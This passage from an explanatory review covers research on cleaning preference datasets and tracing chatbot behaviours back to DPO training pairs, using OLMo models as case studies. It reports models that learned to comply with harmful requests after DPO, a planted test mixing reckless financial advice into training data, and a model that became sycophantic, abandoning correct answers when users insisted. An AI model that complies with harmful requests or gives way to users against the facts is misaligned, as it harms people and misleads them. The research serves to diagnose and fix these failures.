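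| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Self-trained models, suspects removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Self-trained models, suspects reversed | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Outside vote, suspects removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Outside vote, suspects reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

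Removing the examples that outside models flagged as likely errors gave the highest score on all four datasets. Removing those flagged by the self-trained models raised the score slightly on three datasets and lowered it on one, even though Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the data and reported the best of the four results. The analysis of local error rates would predict this, since an outside model learns only the mistakes in its own training data.

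Outside models probably share some of those mistakes, since they also learned from people who may like long or confident responses. The reward model that did the scoring might share them too. The two methods' results were closer when GPT-4o compared the chatbots with one trained on uncleaned data. On HH-RLHF, the outside vote won or tied 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the self-trained models. On UltraFeedback, the self-trained models did better. With 200 prompts per comparison, differences of 3 points are weak evidence that either method is better.

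A method that ignored the labels did even better, as measured by GPT-4o. It kept the 6,000 most complex prompts in each dataset, and the resulting chatbot won or tied 76% of the time on HH-RLHF and 78% on PKU-SafeRLHF, the best results on both. Cleaning can evidently improve a chatbot without identifying wrong labels, so a better chatbot is weak evidence that a method detects errors.

Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the outside models had voted against. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so reversing the label doesn't help.

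### Tracing a chatbot's behaviour to its training pairs

Researchers can also start with something the trained model does wrong, rather than with suspected labels, and look for the preference pairs that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does this for OLMo 2 7B, an open language model whose developers released the training data and the checkpoints before and after DPO. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor, but afterwards it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

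The method compares activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text:

1. Collect 150 harmful requests that the earlier checkpoint refuses and the later one answers.
2. For each request, subtract the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then average the results into one vector, the probe.
3. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtract the rejected response's activations from the chosen one's.
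4. Rank the pairs by how closely this difference points in the same direction as the probe.

The top pairs were easy to recognise as mistakes, at least by the standards of a safety policy, because the prompt asked for something crude or harmful, the chosen response complied, and the rejected one refused. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and reversing their labels reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability. With that many pairs, the probe worked better than a gradient-based influence method and a language model used to judge toxicity, and it cost about a tenth as much. The other two methods worked better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

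The labels in this dataset came from language models, so the experiment tests systematic errors but not human ones. Its 150 requests serve as a trusted reference set, and the researchers could write them only because they knew what had gone wrong. *Concept Influence* (2026) connects the two approaches mathematically by showing that simple probe scores are first-order approximations of an influence function that targets a concept inside the model. It also shows that the probe scores perform about as well and are more than ten times as fast.

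Other behaviours have proved much harder to trace. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven habits that a model picked up from example responses rather than preference pairs. The habits included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by influence, probes and a language model's judgement. Removing the top 10% generally reduced a habit no more than removing a random 10%, except for refusals. Phrases like "your feelings are valid" appeared in only about 0.2% of the examples, yet the model used them just as often after filtering.

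The same methods had worked on a planted problem, but they did not have the same success with habits the trained model had acquired naturally. In the planted test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then removed the 6,000 that each method ranked as most suspicious. Influence found 71% of the bad examples, a probe 76% and the language model 97%. Random removal would find half.

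Preference data can have the same problem even when the individual labels look right. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3 7B, a later model in the same family. They asked it factual questions that it could answer, then told it it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. They ranked the DPO pairs with Goodfire's method, removed the top 60,000 of about 260,000, and retrained. The retrained model switched about as often as the one trained on all the pairs.

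No individual pair seemed to teach this behaviour. Only 11 pairs contained a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model wrongly giving way. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time, so the labels mostly penalised unjustified agreement.

The cause was how the developers had built the dataset. In nearly half of the pairs, the chosen response came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. The large model writes better responses but gives way to users 22.5 times as often. DPO trains a model to resemble the source of the chosen responses and differ from the source of the rejected ones, and it seems to pass on the tendency to give way through small differences spread over all the pairs. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs with every label reversed, the model gave way only 0.6%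 of the time, compared with 35% for the original labels. About 75,000 random pairs were enough for the full effect, so removing a minority of the data could not prevent it.

Human preference data may contain a milder version of this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that when users are usually right, annotators can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. Rechecking the labels wouldn't reveal a mistake in either case. Blank and colleagues instead suggest taking the chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic.
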